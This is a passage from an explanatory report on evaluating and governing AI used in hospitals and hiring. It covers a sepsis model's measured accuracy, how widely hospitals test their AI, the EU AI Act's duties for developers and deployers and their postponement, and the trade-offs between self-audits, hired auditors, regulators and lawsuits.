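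The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour with no blood count available, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases there. The lower figure is partly excusable, since it would be hard to give an early warning about someone who arrives already ill.

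The study identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so it counted patients who never received them as not having sepsis. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, doctors treat 80 of them, and the model flags 48 of those 80. The study would report that the model caught 60% of cases. The true figure would be 50% if the model flagged only 2 of the 20 untreated patients, and 65% if it flagged 17. The study would count those 17 correct warnings as false alarms, even though doctors needed them most.

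### How many hospitals test their software

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, surveyed US hospitals that used predictive AI. In 2024, 82% said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Fewer said they had tested all or most of their models, but that share rose between 2023 and 2024, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

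These figures may be somewhat optimistic. About half of the hospitals that received the survey answered it, and the figures don't measure how thorough the tests were. Small and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally, and they may also have the fewest people able to do it.

Three quarters of the hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more faults than one, but dividing the task can also make it harder to determine who is responsible for a failure, which is known as the problem of many hands.

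Generative AI is harder to test than predictive AI. A hospital can check a sepsis score against later diagnoses, but to find out how often an AI-generated summary leaves out something important, clinicians have to compare a sample of summaries with the full records. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier.

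### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act gives both the developer and the deployer of a high-risk system duties to test, record and monitor it:

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the quality of training data, tests the system and writes instructions | Assigns competent reviewers and tells workers about the system |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the technical documentation for ten years | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
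| During use | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents to regulators | Follows the instructions, watches for problems and reports them |

A deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It takes on the developer's duties if it sells the system under its own name, substantially modifies it or turns it into a high-risk system by using it for a new purpose. A ride platform that builds its own software has both sets of duties from the start.

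This division makes sense for a model that works much the same way everywhere. It works less well when the fault comes from combining a developer's score with an employer's threshold. The developer might test its software at a threshold of 50 and find no problem, while an employer that uses 80 rejects most of the women. The employer has to monitor the system, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to calculate selection rates by sex.

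The developer of hiring software can also certify, without an outside auditor, that the software meets the rules. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties as "predominantly self-regulatory". Regulators can demand the documentation and logs afterwards, and can fine a company that breaks these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits.

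### Why the EU postponed these duties

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The second date generally applies to diagnostic software. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones.

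The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the delay gives policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. This is a fair reason to postpone some duties. A developer has to make its system sufficiently accurate, and without an agreed standard it might pay for one set of tests in 2026 and a different set in 2027.

But an employer doesn't need a technical standard to keep a log or tell an applicant that software scored her. In January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities made a similar point when they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

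The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Developers of hiring software therefore have 16 more months to release systems that may never have to meet the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply, but private employers can keep using exempt systems. The GDPR and discrimination law still protect applicants.

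### Who pays, who sees the data and who can punish

A company can audit itself or hire an auditor, a regulator can investigate it, and the people it harmed can sue:

| | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | The developer or deployer | Its own staff | Nobody outside the company |
| Hired auditor | Usually the company under audit | The auditor, as far as the company allows | Nobody directly, though a published result can lead to a lawsuit |
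| Regulator | Mostly taxpayers | Officials, as far as their powers and staffing allow | The regulator, subject to appeal |
| Private lawsuit | The claimants or their lawyers, who may recover costs if they win | Lawyers and experts, as far as the court orders | The court, through damages and orders |

A self-audit is the quickest way to fix a fault, because the company has the records and can change the software the same day. But the company can keep the results to itself, as Workday has done with its bias tests.

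A hired auditor is more independent, but wants the company's business again next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that rated software against its own standards. They found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers that failed may not have published their audits. Neither explanation is reassuring for applicants, who can't tell which is right.

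A regulator doesn't depend on the company for money and can look at many employers at once. But it may lack the staff or the will to do so, as New York's department did for two years. It can also be slow, as the French drivers found while they waited for the Dutch authority to fine Uber.

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that no voluntary audit would publish, such as UnitedHealth's records of how it paid and disciplined its staff. But lawyers tend to take cases where the likely damages would cover their costs, which usually means one very large loss or thousands of similar ones. Lawsuits also depend on records that still exist. A European applicant who learns a year later that software rejected her may find that the employer has already deleted the log, since the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is only six months.
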